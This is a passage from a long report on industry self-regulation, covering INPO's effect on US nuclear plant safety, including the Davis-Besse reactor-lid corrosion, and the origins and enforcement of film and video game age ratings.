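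INPO kept all its operating members. In its 2007 report, INPO said companies had reaffirmed its mission and still saw a need to share operating experience, even though some of them now competed. The companies limited the sharing of commercial information, and INPO kept data on costs and power marketing private where appropriate.

Davis and Wolfram used 40 years of records on individual reactors to measure how the sales affected output. Only about half the reactors were sold, so they could compare those with the ones that stayed under regulation. They found that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10 per cent increase in operating performance, mainly because reactors spent less time shut down. The extra electricity was worth about $2.5 billion a year. Karney (2019), in *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation*, repeated the analysis with more years of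 data and found that the effect of the sales held up.

More output could have come at the expense of safety, for instance if owners rushed maintenance to restart sooner. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) tested this using difference-in-differences, which takes the change in safety at the plants that companies sold and subtracts the change over the same period at the plants they kept. This removes the effect of anything that affected the whole industry equally, such as a new federal rule.

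Hausman found that safety had, if anything, improved at the sold plants. Fires, serious enforcement actions, workers' radiation doses and unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction all fell relative to the other plants. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare, and none of the four measures directly captures the risk of a catastrophe, which matters most.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the evidence on unplanned emergency shutdowns. After they corrected what they saw as problems with the method and data, the effect of the sales was much smaller, and it became statistically insignificant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply in the same volume. The improvement is therefore doubtful, but neither study found that competition had made the plants less safe.

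Hausman's explanation is that an owner in a competitive market loses money whenever its reactor stops. Picker (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*, puts the profit from one more hour of operation at about $120,000 for a typical plant. At that rate, a safety problem that closes the plant for a month would cost more than $80 million in lost profit, before repairs. INPO's advice on avoiding breakdowns became more valuable to owners when they began to compete.

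The explanation depends on a regulator that will shut an unsafe plant, and Hausman warns that the result might not hold if safety rules became less strict. The NRC has recently cut inspections, which makes this a practical concern. Hausman also thought that an owner about to close a plant might skip some repairs, which fits the repeated-game argument.

Self-regulation can therefore work among competitors, at least once it is well established. INPO was about 20 years old when the sales began, and competing companies might have been less willing to found it. The studies also cannot show how much INPO contributed, because the plants in both groups belonged to it. Comparing the two groups would not reveal whether companies everywhere had become a little more guarded with one another.

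Competition to sell electricity also puts unusually little pressure on safety. Customers cannot tell one reactor's power from another's, so owners do best by keeping their plants running, which mostly requires the care that INPO asks for anyway. Competition would be a greater threat in an industry where a firm could get ahead by releasing a new product before finishing the safety work.

### Reactor start-ups

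The new reactor companies compete more like this. They are racing to prove rival designs, and their main asset is often what they know. Jeff Place, the INPO executive, told Gallier that protecting intellectual property was an understandable concern and that INPO was drawing up non-disclosure agreements so developers could talk to it. By April 2026 it had signed them with seven companies, according to Camacho, and was in early talks with five more.

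Another 11 reactor vendors had already joined INPO's supplier programme, including established manufacturers such as Westinghouse and newer firms such as X-energy and NuScale. Oklo, a start-up backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, hoped to join as early as this year. Suppliers exchange experience with INPO's members, a much lighter commitment than having INPO inspect and grade a plant they operate.

Some start-ups can also run a reactor without the NRC licence that kept the group closed. Under a federal pilot programme, the Department of Energy can authorise test reactors, so their developers do not yet need that licence. Five reactor designs reached a self-sustaining chain reaction between June and early November 2026, according to POWER Magazine's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026). Three pilot companies, Antares, Valar and Aalo, had done so by July, according to ANS's *Developers, officials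 talk advanced reactor outlook with NRC*. None of the three was in INPO's supplier programme in April. Place said in January that INPO had not decided what to do about the pilot reactors, but expected further talks with their owners once they went commercial.

These reactors are small and experimental, and a company does not need INPO's full attention to run a test. The start-ups will have more reason to join when they go commercial. Those that apply for a conventional NRC licence will have to meet the training rule, usually through INPO accreditation, and insurers will want to know how well they run their plants. But a start-up that depends on its next round of investment may give little weight to the long term, and it has few assets to lose if something goes wrong, so the established owners have much more at stake in its conduct than it has in theirs.

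TerraPower, which Bill Gates helped to found, has gone furthest. Its *CEO Statement* (2026) describes it as an operating member in support of its first plant, Kemmerer Unit 1 in Wyoming, where construction began in April. The company has no working reactor yet. Nuclear News reports that it plans to apply for an operating licence by March 2028, and it expects to complete the plant in 2030.

Kemmerer's reactor will test how widely INPO's expertise applies, because it uses liquid sodium as its coolant and none of the utilities that would normally supply peers runs a commercial reactor of that kind. Place argues that much of INPO's experience will still apply, because people make similar mistakes in any control room and the equipment that turns heat into electricity is often much the same. INPO staff have also worked at a gas-cooled reactor at Shidao Bay in China, which they visit several times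 a year. This is a reasonable argument for training, management and turbines, but INPO will have to hire or train people who know the reactor technology, and for some years there will be few other plants to compare it with.

The owners are changing too. *Landmark NRC Construction Permit Ushers in Next Phase for Dow’s Xe-100 HTGR* (Patel, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the NRC issued a construction permit for a gas-cooled reactor project of the chemical company Dow, the agency's first for that type of reactor in nearly six decades. Dow has a large business that does not depend on nuclear power, while a utility that runs several reactors has most of its reputation tied to it, so the other owners may have less influence over Dow than over one another.

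## Whether INPO made nuclear plants safer

American reactors run far more reliably than they did when INPO began, and their staff receive much less radiation. It is harder to establish how much of this INPO caused, because federal rules, equipment and ownership changed over the same period.

### The record since 1980

The figures in this table come from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) report *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020). NEI lobbies for the industry, so it had reason to choose flattering measures, but it took most of them from long-running INPO and NRC series.

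| Measure | Start | Middle | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability factor, median reactor | 62.7% (1980) | 91.1% (2000) | 93.4% (2018) |
| Automatic scrams a year, median reactor | 7.3 (1980) | 0 (2000) | 0 (2018) |
| All scrams, whole industry | 285 (1988) | 92 (2000) | 48 (2019) |
| Reactors meeting the goal for safety-system availability | 98% (2004) | 93% (2010) | 97% (2018) |

The capability factor is INPO's variant of the capacity factor that does not count lost output against a plant if its managers could not have prevented the loss. It is a weak measure of safety. Part of its rise comes from faster refuelling, which now takes about a third as long as in the early 1990s, and a company can also keep output high for a while by putting off repairs.

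Unplanned shutdowns (scrams) are more informative because each one puts the reactor through rapid changes in temperature and pressure, and the plant then depends on its cooling systems to remove the remaining heat. A regulator quoted in Nichols and Wildavsky's *Nuclear Power Regulation* compared frequent scrams to using a car's emergency brake at every stop. The decline in scrams seems to have slowed since 2019. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, an unofficial tally, lists 779 since 2011, including 19 in 2026. If its count for 2011 to 2019 matches NEI's total of 498, there were about 44 a year from 2020 to 2025.

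The safety-system figures cover three standby systems that a plant needs in an emergency. NEI writes that every INPO and NRC indicator has improved over the past 20 years. On its own chart, however, the safety-system figure, which had little room to rise, was slightly lower in 2018 than in 2004.

Workers' radiation exposure had fallen to about a sixth of its 1985 level by 2009, according to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) figures that the Nuclear Energy Institute's chief executive quoted in testimony to a Senate subcommittee (Fertel 2009, *Statement for the Record*). The average number of significant events at reactors had dropped to nearly zero over 20 years, and INPO counted none in 2018. In fiscal year 2025, no event at a commercial nuclear plant met the NRC's criteria for an "abnormal occurrence".

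INPO itself collects the figures on capability, safety systems, fuel, water chemistry and collective radiation dose. The NRC keeps separate indicators, including scrams per 7,000 hours of operation and failures of safety systems, but these also come from the plants. Some of these figures are easy to check. A plant sells its electricity, so it cannot overstate its output for long, and the NRC's resident inspectors would notice a scram. The availability of a standby pump is easier to exaggerate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has no stake in the industry, and its injury rates show that nuclear workers are about three times as safe as others in electricity generation.

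Averages also hide the troubled plants, which matter most. The American Nuclear Society's *WANO/INPO 2012 data show reduced radiation exposure* reported good results for the year and noted that long shutdowns at two such plants, San Onofre and Fort Calhoun, had hardly affected those results.

### What else changed

Fertel told the senators that the "proof" of INPO's impact was the steady improvement in plant performance since Three Mile Island. In the same testimony, he gave several other reasons for the improvement.

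After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC made owners upgrade instruments, piping, fire protection and backup cooling, and expanded its resident inspector programme. In 1979 the whole industry shared four control-room simulators. By 2009 every plant had its own, and each crew trained in it every six weeks. INPO's accreditation and the NRC's examinations both encouraged this, so their effects would be hard to separate even with a complete history.

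Some of the new rules may have done harm. Nichols and Wildavsky argued in 1987 that safety devices can interfere with one another. An NRC inspector told them that "four snubbers have become 4,000 or 5,000 snubbers". These devices hold pipes steady in an earthquake, but they get in the way of workers inspecting the pipes and add to the stress on the pipes in normal operation. If such problems were common, plants improved in spite of some of the rules, and INPO would deserve more of the credit. But Nichols and Wildavsky give examples and do not measure the overall effect.

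Operators were also gaining experience. Many reactors started up only in the 1980s, and a new plant tends to break down often while its staff find the faults. Some of the fall in scrams after 1988 would therefore have happened without INPO.

Equipment became more reliable, partly because of INPO. NEI attributes some of the fall in scrams to INPO's work on "single point vulnerabilities", parts whose failure alone would shut down a reactor. But the NRC's Maintenance Rule, which requires plants to monitor the equipment that matters most for safety, had a similar aim.

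Closing the weakest plants would raise the average even if no plant improved. NEI tested this for the NRC's indicators and found that leaving out plants closed since 2000 barely changed the results. The test does not cover the 1980s and 1990s, when most of the improvement happened.

Consolidation and competition probably came too late to explain most of the change. The industry's scrams fell from 285 in 1988 to 80 in 1998, when utilities were only beginning to sell their reactors, and the gains that Davis and Wolfram found came after that. Even before the sales, owners had some financial reason to run their plants well, because a few states had tied payments to performance in the 1980s.

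### Comparisons that help a little

Every American nuclear utility joined INPO, so researchers have no similar American plants outside it to compare with its members. The years before and after its founding are also hard to compare, because INPO's figures start in 1980 and do not show whether plants were already improving. The NRC also began its own reforms after Three Mile Island, the same accident that led to INPO's founding.

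One way to estimate INPO's effect is to compare American plants with foreign ones. In 2019 INPO's chief executive, Robert Willard, testified that the United States had the best national record on the World Association of Nuclear Operators' index, which combines 12 measures of safety and reliability. But other countries improved too. Nuclear Engineering International's *A limit to improvement* describes several years of consistent gains on all the association's indicators before some levelled off. The association has also spread INPO's methods abroad, so foreign plants do not show what would have happened without those methods.

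The timing loosely fits INPO's account. Scrams fell fastest in the decade after 1988, the year Philadelphia Electric's top executives lost their jobs over Peach Bottom. This is roughly what one would expect if their removal frightened other chief executives. But the new reactors of the 1980s were getting past their early operating problems in the same decade, which could also explain some of the decline.

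If INPO made plants safer, those with poor grades should have improved faster than the rest, because INPO concentrates on them. The weaker plants did improve. By about 2018, a plant at the top of the lowest quarter on INPO's performance index scored better than the median plant had in 2006. But the NRC also concentrates on weak plants, and a plant that has just had an unusually bad year will usually look better the next year whatever anyone does. A fairer test would compare plants that narrowly earned a 2 with plants that narrowly missed it, but only someone with access to INPO's confidential files could do that.

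The most persuasive evidence comes from areas where INPO asks for more than the law does. For example, the share of reactors without fuel leaks has risen steadily. Better fuel and owners' desire to avoid the cost of leaks may have contributed, but the NRC's limits cannot explain the change because they allow some leaks.

### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse were repairing a cracked nozzle, one of the tubes that carry control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel. As they withdrew their machine, the nozzle tipped to one side, though more than six inches of solid steel should have held it in place.

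The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* describes a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches through the steel of the lid, down to a thin stainless steel lining. The lining was meant to prevent corrosion, but at the cavity it alone had been holding in water at about 2,150 pounds per square inch. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), a group that opposes nuclear power, reports that the lining was three-sixteenths of an inch thick and had bulged.

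If the lining had burst, coolant would have poured out of the top of the reactor. The plant had emergency pumps for such a break, which could have kept the core from melting if they had worked. Nobody knows how long the lining would have lasted. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* notes that workers found the cavity by chance. GAO's *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Plant* (2004) called it the most serious safety issue the industry had faced since Three Mile Island.

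The cause was well known. Reactors of this type have boric acid in their cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction. When the water leaks through a crack, it turns to steam and leaves the acid behind, and wet acid can eat through ordinary steel at up to four inches a year. French operators had found a cracked nozzle in 1991. In 1993 American owners of Babcock & Wilcox reactors warned that a leak could corrode the lid. They expected the acid to leave large deposits that inspections would catch in time, and the NRC accepted this.

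Davis-Besse had many acid deposits. In 1998 its staff found that acid had damaged three nuts on a valve and completely dissolved one of them. Between November 1998 and May 1999 they had to clean acid off the air coolers in the reactor building 17 times. Filters that normally lasted a month sometimes clogged within a day, and in 1999 a laboratory found iron oxide in them, a sign that steel was rusting somewhere. In 2000 workers saw red, lava-like deposits on the reactor lid. They had removed only some of the deposits when managers, anxious to restart on schedule, had the cleaning equipment taken away. The plant's quality auditors praised the cleaning based on the paperwork.

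The NRC's task force found that the plant had put production first. Its engineering budget fell by almost 60 per cent after inflation between 1991 and 2001. On at least 11 occasions, managers deferred a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect. The staff understood the danger in principle. In May 2001 a Davis-Besse engineer gave a talk on the damaged valve at an industry workshop and ended with the slide "May your boric acid always be white!" The lid at Davis-Besse was covered in red acid, which is a sign of rust.

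### Why INPO and the NRC missed it

An outline of one of INPO's earlier evaluations of Davis-Besse is public because the NRC's chairman described it in a 1994 letter to a senator. INPO made five findings in January 1993, none about corrosion, and the executive summary mentioned only strengths. The findings covered teamwork among control-room crews, late reports to INPO's equipment database, the accuracy of radiation badges and two weaknesses in training.

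The hole formed years after 1993, so INPO could not have seen it then. But one of the training findings was that many radiation technicians did not know the lessons of incidents at other plants. In 2002 the NRC's task force found much the same ignorance among the plant's engineers and managers, who were generally unaware that acid had caused unexpectedly severe corrosion at two other plants in 1987.

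The later evaluations matter more, because the plant had been restarting with acid on its lid since at least 1996, and at its usual interval INPO would have visited about three times between then and 2002. The task force reports that some "third-party reviews" noted the leaks and the corroded nuts without connecting them. It does not name the reviewers, though INPO was probably among them. The criticism is serious because INPO's teams are supposed to combine small observations into a judgement about management. They might not have been able to inspect the lid, but the clogged filters and repeated cleaning were in the plant's records.

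The NRC had even more evidence of the problem. Its regional staff discussed the leaks and their symptoms for about three years. In 2000 a resident inspector learned of the acid on the lid but did not tell the supervisor. The regional office considered Davis-Besse a good performer and was busy with plants it thought were worse. On the same day in April 2002, the NRC announced that the plant was rated one of the country's best and reported how badly the corrosion had reduced safety (Lochbaum 2016, *Rapid Regulator Response*).

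The NRC also let Davis-Besse run longer than the agency had wanted. After another plant found dangerous cracks in 2001, the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until spring. The NRC drafted an order to shut the plant, then settled for a shutdown by 16 February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that staff had agreed largely out of concern for the company's finances, but the NRC's chairman attacked that finding, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*.

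That year, Nuclear Engineering International reported that checks at similar reactors had found nothing comparable. The NRC nevertheless introduced new inspection requirements, and many owners replaced their reactor lids. The NRC did not consider FirstEnergy's organisational problems solved until 2009. GAO thought the NRC's changes left a gap, because the NRC had no plans for a better way to recognise a plant in decline.

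Besides its industry-wide review and corrosion inspections, INPO worked with an industry group on INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*, probably with Davis-Besse in mind. These were sensible responses, but they do not show that INPO would recognise a different problem at another plant whose figures looked good.

### What decades without a meltdown can prove

Critics of the industry argue that a good everyday record reveals little about the risk of disaster. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in systems as complex and tightly connected as a reactor, small failures will sometimes combine in ways nobody foresaw, however hard people try to prevent it. In *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics, Fukushima Reignites the Never-Ending Debate*, Cooper (2012) also considers nuclear accidents impossible to predict, and lists the failure of voluntary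 self-regulation among the flaws found in reviews of past accidents. The argument about prediction is stronger, because those reviews mostly concern Three Mile Island, which happened before INPO existed, and Fukushima, so they are not good evidence about INPO.

American reactors have operated without a meltdown since 1980, for a total of about 4,500 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year is one reactor-year). If the chance of a meltdown were p per reactor-year, the probability of this record would be about e^(−4,500p), which is 5 per cent when p is 1 in 1,500. By the usual statistical standard, the record therefore rules out only risks higher than about 1 in 1,500. At that rate, a fleet of 95 reactors would have a meltdown about every 16 years, which few people would call safe.

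The record does not even prove that the risk has fallen since 1979. American reactors had accumulated roughly 500 reactor-years before Three Mile Island. If the risk had stayed constant and one meltdown occurred in 5,000 reactor-years, there would be a one in ten chance that it happened in the first 500.

The industry's best reply is that safety can be measured without waiting for meltdowns. A meltdown usually requires something to go wrong and several safeguards to fail, and the individual failures are common enough to count. The NRC looks for precursors, which are events that took a plant part of the way to core damage, and reports on them each year, most recently in its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026). It also has computer models that combine the frequency of each type of failure to estimate how often a core would be damaged.

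NEI ran the NRC's models for six types of plant, first with failure rates from around the early 1990s and then with recent ones. The estimated risk fell by a factor of 2.7 to 6.8, with an average of 4.3. For one common Westinghouse design, it fell from about 1 in 10,000 a year to about 1 in 69,000. Because NEI changed only the data, the drop does not reflect improvements in the models or the benefit of new safety equipment and procedures.

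This is much better evidence than the absence of meltdowns, but NEI explains that such models assume a plant complies fully with its regulations. Davis-Besse did not, and the models leave out failures like its managers' neglect. The absence of meltdowns can't make up for that omission, because even if the true risk were 1 in 10,000 a year per reactor, several times what the models now suggest for that Westinghouse design, American reactors would have had nearly a two in three chance of getting through the period since 1980 without one.

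### How much credit INPO deserves

INPO probably deserves substantial credit for fewer breakdowns and better-trained crews. It worked on these problems directly, the gains began before the industry's ownership changed, and plants improved even where the law did not require it. But the NRC's actions after 1979 also contributed, and nobody can quantify INPO's share.

INPO's effect on the risk of a catastrophe is much less certain. Plants that break down less often should come close to a meltdown less often, and the NRC's models support this for pumps, valves and other equipment. But the models barely account for managers who ignore warnings, and INPO's inspections did not stop managers at Davis-Besse from doing so.

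## Film and video game ratings: how they were set up and how they work

American films and video games carry age ratings that no law requires. Each industry set up its rating board while legislators were threatening to do the job themselves, and both boards have lasted for decades. Their task is narrower than INPO's, because they tell parents what is in a finished product, while INPO tries to change how its members work.

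### Local censors and the Production Code

Chicago created the country's first film censorship board in 1907 and put the police in charge of it. Over the next two decades, seven states and more than 100 cities set up their own, according to MPAA's *G is for Golden* (2018), a history by the film studios' trade association. The boards objected to different things, so studios had to cut several versions of the same film. Pennsylvania's censors disliked references to pregnancy because many children still believed in the stork, while Boston's banned certain content only on Sundays. The studios could not claim a right to free speech, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1915 that films were "a business, pure and simple".

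In 1922 the studios formed an association under William Hays, an official from President Harding's administration, hoping to prevent further censorship. Hays issued a list of "Don'ts and Be Carefuls" in 1927, which grew into the Motion Picture Production Code of 1930. The Code had little force until 1934, when the association set up an office to approve films before release. A studio that released a film without the office's certificate then risked a $25,000 fine.

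The Code went much further than a rating, because it limited what adults as well as children could see. It restricted "lustful" kissing, and an early version banned interracial relationships. Joseph Breen, its chief enforcer, used a rule against offending other countries to stop several anti-Nazi films before the Second World War.

The Code weakened as the courts limited censorship. In 1952 the Supreme Court reversed itself and gave films First Amendment protection, and in 1965 it held that only a court could impose a final ban on a film. Studios could also see that breaking the Code was profitable. *Some Like It Hot*, with its cross-dressing, gambling and gangsters, was one of the biggest hits of 1959. The association had loosened the rules in 1956, but ten years later its new president, Jack Valenti, was still negotiating over whether *Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?* could use the word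 "screw". The same year, *Blowup* came out without the association's approval.

### The ratings of 1968

Valenti proposed letting filmmakers show what they liked and telling parents what the films contained. Censorship was still a danger, since Dallas had set up a new board in 1965. John Fithian, a later head of the theatre owners' association, said that a patchwork of local rules would have stopped theatres from showing a single version of a film nationwide. The theatre owners therefore became partners in the scheme, which began in November 1968 with four ratings: G, M, R and X. Maryland closed the last state censorship board in 1981.

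M later became PG, for "parental guidance". In 1984 many parents were angry that *Indiana Jones and the Temple of Doom*, a PG film, showed a man's beating heart torn from his chest. Its director, Steven Spielberg, suggested a rating between PG and R, and Valenti introduced PG-13 that year. In 1990 NC-17 replaced X, which the pornography industry had taken over, and the board began adding short explanations to its ratings. The explanation for *Twister*, for example, was "intense depiction of very bad weather". Deseret News (2025) reported that the association disclosed little about its criteria until it published a guide to the common descriptors.

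The threat of legislation returned after the 1999 Columbine school shooting, when some legislators wanted to write the ratings into law. The theatre owners joined President Clinton at the White House to announce that they would check young people's identification at R-rated films.

### How a film gets its rating

The Motion Picture Association's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020) require its members to submit every film they plan to show in American theatres. Other companies may submit theirs, and most of the films the board rated in 2017 came from independents. The fee depends on the film's cost and the company's income.

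The board has between eight and 13 raters, all of them parents with no other ties to the entertainment industry. They must have a child aged five to 15 when they join, and most serve for no more than seven years. The board names its chair and senior raters but keeps the rest anonymous so that studios and campaigners cannot lobby them.

Suppose a studio wants a PG-13 for a war film in which a soldier twice shouts the same sexual swear word. The raters watch the whole film together, and each fills in a ballot before anyone discusses it. A senior rater then announces the result and leads a discussion to settle on the rating that the raters think most American parents would choose. The rules require an R for more than one use of such a word, unless two-thirds of the raters think most parents would accept it in context. In this case fewer than two-thirds do, so the film gets an R.

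The studio can accept the R, or cut one of the words and resubmit the film at no extra charge. It can also appeal to a board made up mostly of people from studios, distributors and theatre chains. The board watches the film, and each side has 15 minutes to make its case. The studio may not argue that an R would cost it money. It can ask only for the next milder rating, and it wins only if two-thirds of those voting find the original "clearly erroneous". Companies had appealed 428 of nearly 30,000 ratings by 2018 and won 165 times. Appeals are probably rare because editing is easier. A company outside the association can also refuse the rating and release the film without one.

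### The Senate hearings on video games

The fullest account of how game ratings began is an oral history by Blake Harris. The game industry's ratings board commissioned it, so it favors the board, but the executives interviewed are fairly frank about their motives.

*Prologue and Part 1* (Harris 2019) describes the release of *Mortal Kombat*, a violent fighting game, in September 1993. Sega kept the blood and put its own "mature" rating on the box. Nintendo had the blood removed, and its version sold far fewer copies. Sega's president, Tom Kalinske, thought Sega's version had outsold Nintendo's by five to one. Nintendo learned that a company that restrains itself alone can lose customers to a competitor. A shared rating system avoided this problem because companies could keep selling violent games as long as they labelled them.

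Sega and Nintendo still could not agree on a rating system. Kalinske urged Nintendo to adopt Sega's ratings or something similar, and offered to seek help from Congress if antitrust law was the obstacle. Nintendo refused to use anything Sega had created.

Pressure from Congress pushed the industry toward a common rating system. Senator Joseph Lieberman announced in November 1993 that he would introduce legislation, and he and Senator Herb Kohl held a hearing on 9 December. Just before it began, the industry said it had agreed in principle on a common system. The Digital Antiquarian's *The Ratings Game, Part 3* calls the timing an obvious ploy, but notes that parts of the industry had been working on the idea for months. Sega and Nintendo spent much of the hearing attacking each other's games.

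In February 1994 Lieberman introduced a bill to create a five-member federal commission, chosen by the president, to set standards for warning parents about violence and sex in games. A month later Jack Heistand of Electronic Arts told the senators that companies that together held more than 60 per cent of the market would build their own rating system, according to *Part 2* (Harris 2019). The senators were especially pleased that Walmart had agreed to stock only rated games. Lieberman warned that the ratings "must not be a fig leaf", according to Vice's *Inside Nintendo's Plan to Save Video Games From Congress*.

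The film association offered to rate games too. The game companies declined, partly because the studios that ran the association competed with them for people's free time, as Heistand recalls in *Part 3* (Harris 2019). The companies hired Arthur Pober, the educational psychologist who had run Sega's ratings, to design a new system. The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) opened on 16 September 1994, about nine months after the first hearing, which is about as long as the utilities took to set up INPO after Three Mile Island.

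The ESRB at first had a rival board, backed by makers of computer games, which let companies rate their own products. *Part 4* (Harris 2020) suggests that Sony largely settled the contest by requiring ESRB ratings for every game on its new PlayStation, which soon became the console publishers most wanted to be on.

### How a game gets its rating

For a boxed game, the publisher fills in a long questionnaire about content such as violence, sex, language and gambling. It also makes a video of the most extreme content, with enough of the surrounding story to show why, for instance, a character is beheaded. The ESRB's staff check that the video and the questionnaire match.

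The ESRB's raters do not play the game. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a game can last more than 50 hours and unfold differently for each player. The ESRB therefore depends on the publisher's honesty much more than the film board does, since film raters see everything the audience will see.

At least three raters watch the video. Like most film raters, they are anonymous, and they cannot have ties to the industry. Each writes down a rating before they talk, so that nobody just goes along with the others. They vote again afterwards. One of them then explains the result to senior staff, who compare it with past decisions. In an example from *Part 6* (Harris 2020), the raters want to give a Second World War shooting game an M (for ages 17 and up), but the ESRB has rated similar games T (for teenagers) for 12 years. The raters have to explain what makes this one different. The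 staff can overrule the raters but rarely do.

The publisher can accept the rating or change the game and resubmit it. It can also appeal, but publishers rarely do, according to Game Developer. After the game goes on sale, ESRB testers may play it for four or five hours to check that the publisher disclosed everything relevant.

### Why companies take part

A film or game without a rating is hard to sell. Most American theatres refuse to show films that are unrated or rated NC-17, according to the Wikipedia article *Motion Picture Association film rating system*. Every console maker requires games to have an ESRB rating, and so do many large shops and some online stores.

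INPO benefited from having few members. Heistand told the senators that game companies ranged from "garage operations" to multinationals, and he expected them to produce more than 2,500 titles a year. They could never have watched one another as closely as the utilities do. But they all had to sell through a few console makers and retail chains, which could enforce the rules on all of them.

Theatres, shops and Sony had their own reasons to insist on ratings. Theatres and shops deal with the parents who complain, and ratings let Sony sell games for adults while still reassuring families.

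The boards also have legal tools based on trademark and contract. The film association owns the rating symbols, so a company that puts "PG-13" on an unrated film infringes its trademark. The association can also revoke a rating or suspend a distributor from the system for up to 90 days. It defends the symbols outside the film business too. According to CARA, the film rating board, Meta agreed in March 2026 to limit its use of "PG-13" to describe Instagram accounts for teenagers.

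The ESRB's rules on advertising and packaging legally bind publishers of boxed games. Under ESRB's *Advertising Principles and Guidelines*, a publisher that breaks them can receive penalty points, a fine or an order to correct the mistake. Correcting it may mean putting new stickers on every box in the shops, which the ESRB says can cost more than the fine. The maximum fine for hiding content from the raters is $1 million, according to ESRB's *Ratings Process*. The ESRB could also stop rating a publisher's games, as Slashdot's *ESRB Outlines Publisher Fines* noted, which would shut the publisher out of most shops.

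### The "Hot Coffee" case

The ESRB's most serious test came from *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*. The publisher, Take-Two, and its studio, Rockstar, submitted the game in September 2004 to the ESRB, which rated it M. The disc also contained an interactive sex scene that the developers had disabled. They did not tell the ESRB about it, and the ESRB's published rules did not require them to, according to the *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2006) from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the government agency that polices deceptive advertising.

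On 9 June 2005, two days after the PC version came out, players posted a program called "Hot Coffee" that unlocked the scene. On 20 July the ESRB revoked the game's M rating. Take-Two agreed to accept an AO (adults only) rating, to relabel or recall its stock and to release a patch that disabled the scene. Most retailers would not sell AO games. The FTC reported that Take-Two put the cost of returns at $24.5 million. That September Take-Two released a version without the scene, which was again rated M.

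The ESRB acted within six weeks, but it relied on players to find the problem. Most of the punishment came from the shops, and it cost Take-Two far more than the largest fine the ESRB can impose today.

The government was slower. The House of Representatives voted 355 to 21 for an FTC inquiry, according to Dietrich's *Take-Two/Rockstar Settle with FTC over Hot Coffee Mod*. In June 2006 the FTC reached a settlement that imposed no immediate fine but allowed penalties of up to $11,000 for each future violation. The Washington Times (2006) reported complaints from lawmakers that the agency had waited nearly a year and then done very little. Still, the case gave the ratings some government backing. Publishers don't have to get a rating, but the FTC treated it as deceptive to advertise a rating that left out relevant content.

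The ESRB also tightened its own rules, and publishers now have to disclose locked content if it could affect the rating. The $1 million fine dates from 2006, according to the ESRB's timeline. Eric Holder, later the US attorney general, helped shape the tougher policy, according to Axios' *Video game ratings chief reflects on her wild, 20-year ride* (2022). Also in 2006, the ESRB set up a council of retailers, whose members agree to two ESRB audits a year in which undercover shoppers test whether stores sell M-rated games to children.

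### A questionnaire for app stores

The ESRB could not have three raters review a video of every mobile game. In 2011 it introduced an automated questionnaire for downloadable console games. It then joined with rating bodies in Europe and Brazil to offer a similar system to app stores worldwide, as Harris describes in *Content Rated By*.

The developer answers one set of multiple-choice questions, and software applies a different formula for each region. The same answer about nudity might produce a higher age rating in the United States than in Europe, where parents worry about it less. Google's app store, which then had about two million apps, adopted the system in March 2015. Pat Vance, the ESRB's president, said the system rated more games on the first day than the ESRB had in its history.

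Nobody checks an app before it is rated, but the rating bodies test some apps later and can correct a wrong rating in the store almost at once. This protects parents fairly cheaply, but it hardly punishes a developer who lied, since the ESRB reserves its large fines for boxed games. The system is much like the self-rating that the ESRB's rival offered in 1994, but the rating bodies now write the formulas and control the label.

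### *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*

In 2005 California passed a law against selling or renting violent video games to minors. It applied to games that let players kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault a human figure, if the game as a whole appealed to a "deviant or morbid interest", was patently offensive by community standards for minors and had no serious value for them. Such games would have needed an "18" label, and each violation carried a fine of up to $1,000. The industry sued before the state could enforce the law, and the courts blocked it.

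In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down California's law 7–2. It held that games are protected speech, like books and films, and that a state cannot create a new exception for violence aimed at children. California therefore had to show that it had a compelling reason for the law and had drawn it narrowly. The Court found that the state's studies did not prove that violent games make children aggressive. The effects they found were small and no different from those of other media, such as Saturday morning cartoons, which California had not restricted. The state also argued that the law helped parents, but the Court answered that the industry's voluntary ratings already did much of this and that not every parent objected to such games.

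The publishers accepted ratings in 1994 because they feared legislation, and the ratings later helped them defeat it in court. Since *Brown*, they have had much less reason to fear a law like California's. Some threat remains, because the case was mainly about a ban on sales and Congress could still try to require labels alone. Two of the seven justices in the majority also took a narrower view. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, found fault with California's law but was open to the idea that violent games affect children differently from other media.

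The ruling also gives publishers a reason to keep the ratings. If they dropped the system, a state could argue that parents no longer had the help the Court had relied on.

The film industry's Production Code lasted only 16 years after the Supreme Court first gave films constitutional protection. The ESRB has operated for 15 years since *Brown* and looks much more secure. A publisher can release almost any game if it accepts the label, so it would gain little by leaving the rating system and would lose access to every major console.

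## Film and video game ratings: how well they have been kept

A rating restricts what children can buy only if theatres and shops enforce it, and no federal law requires them to. In 2000, the year after the Columbine school shooting, the FTC began sending teenagers to check whether theatres and shops were enforcing ratings.

### The undercover shoppers

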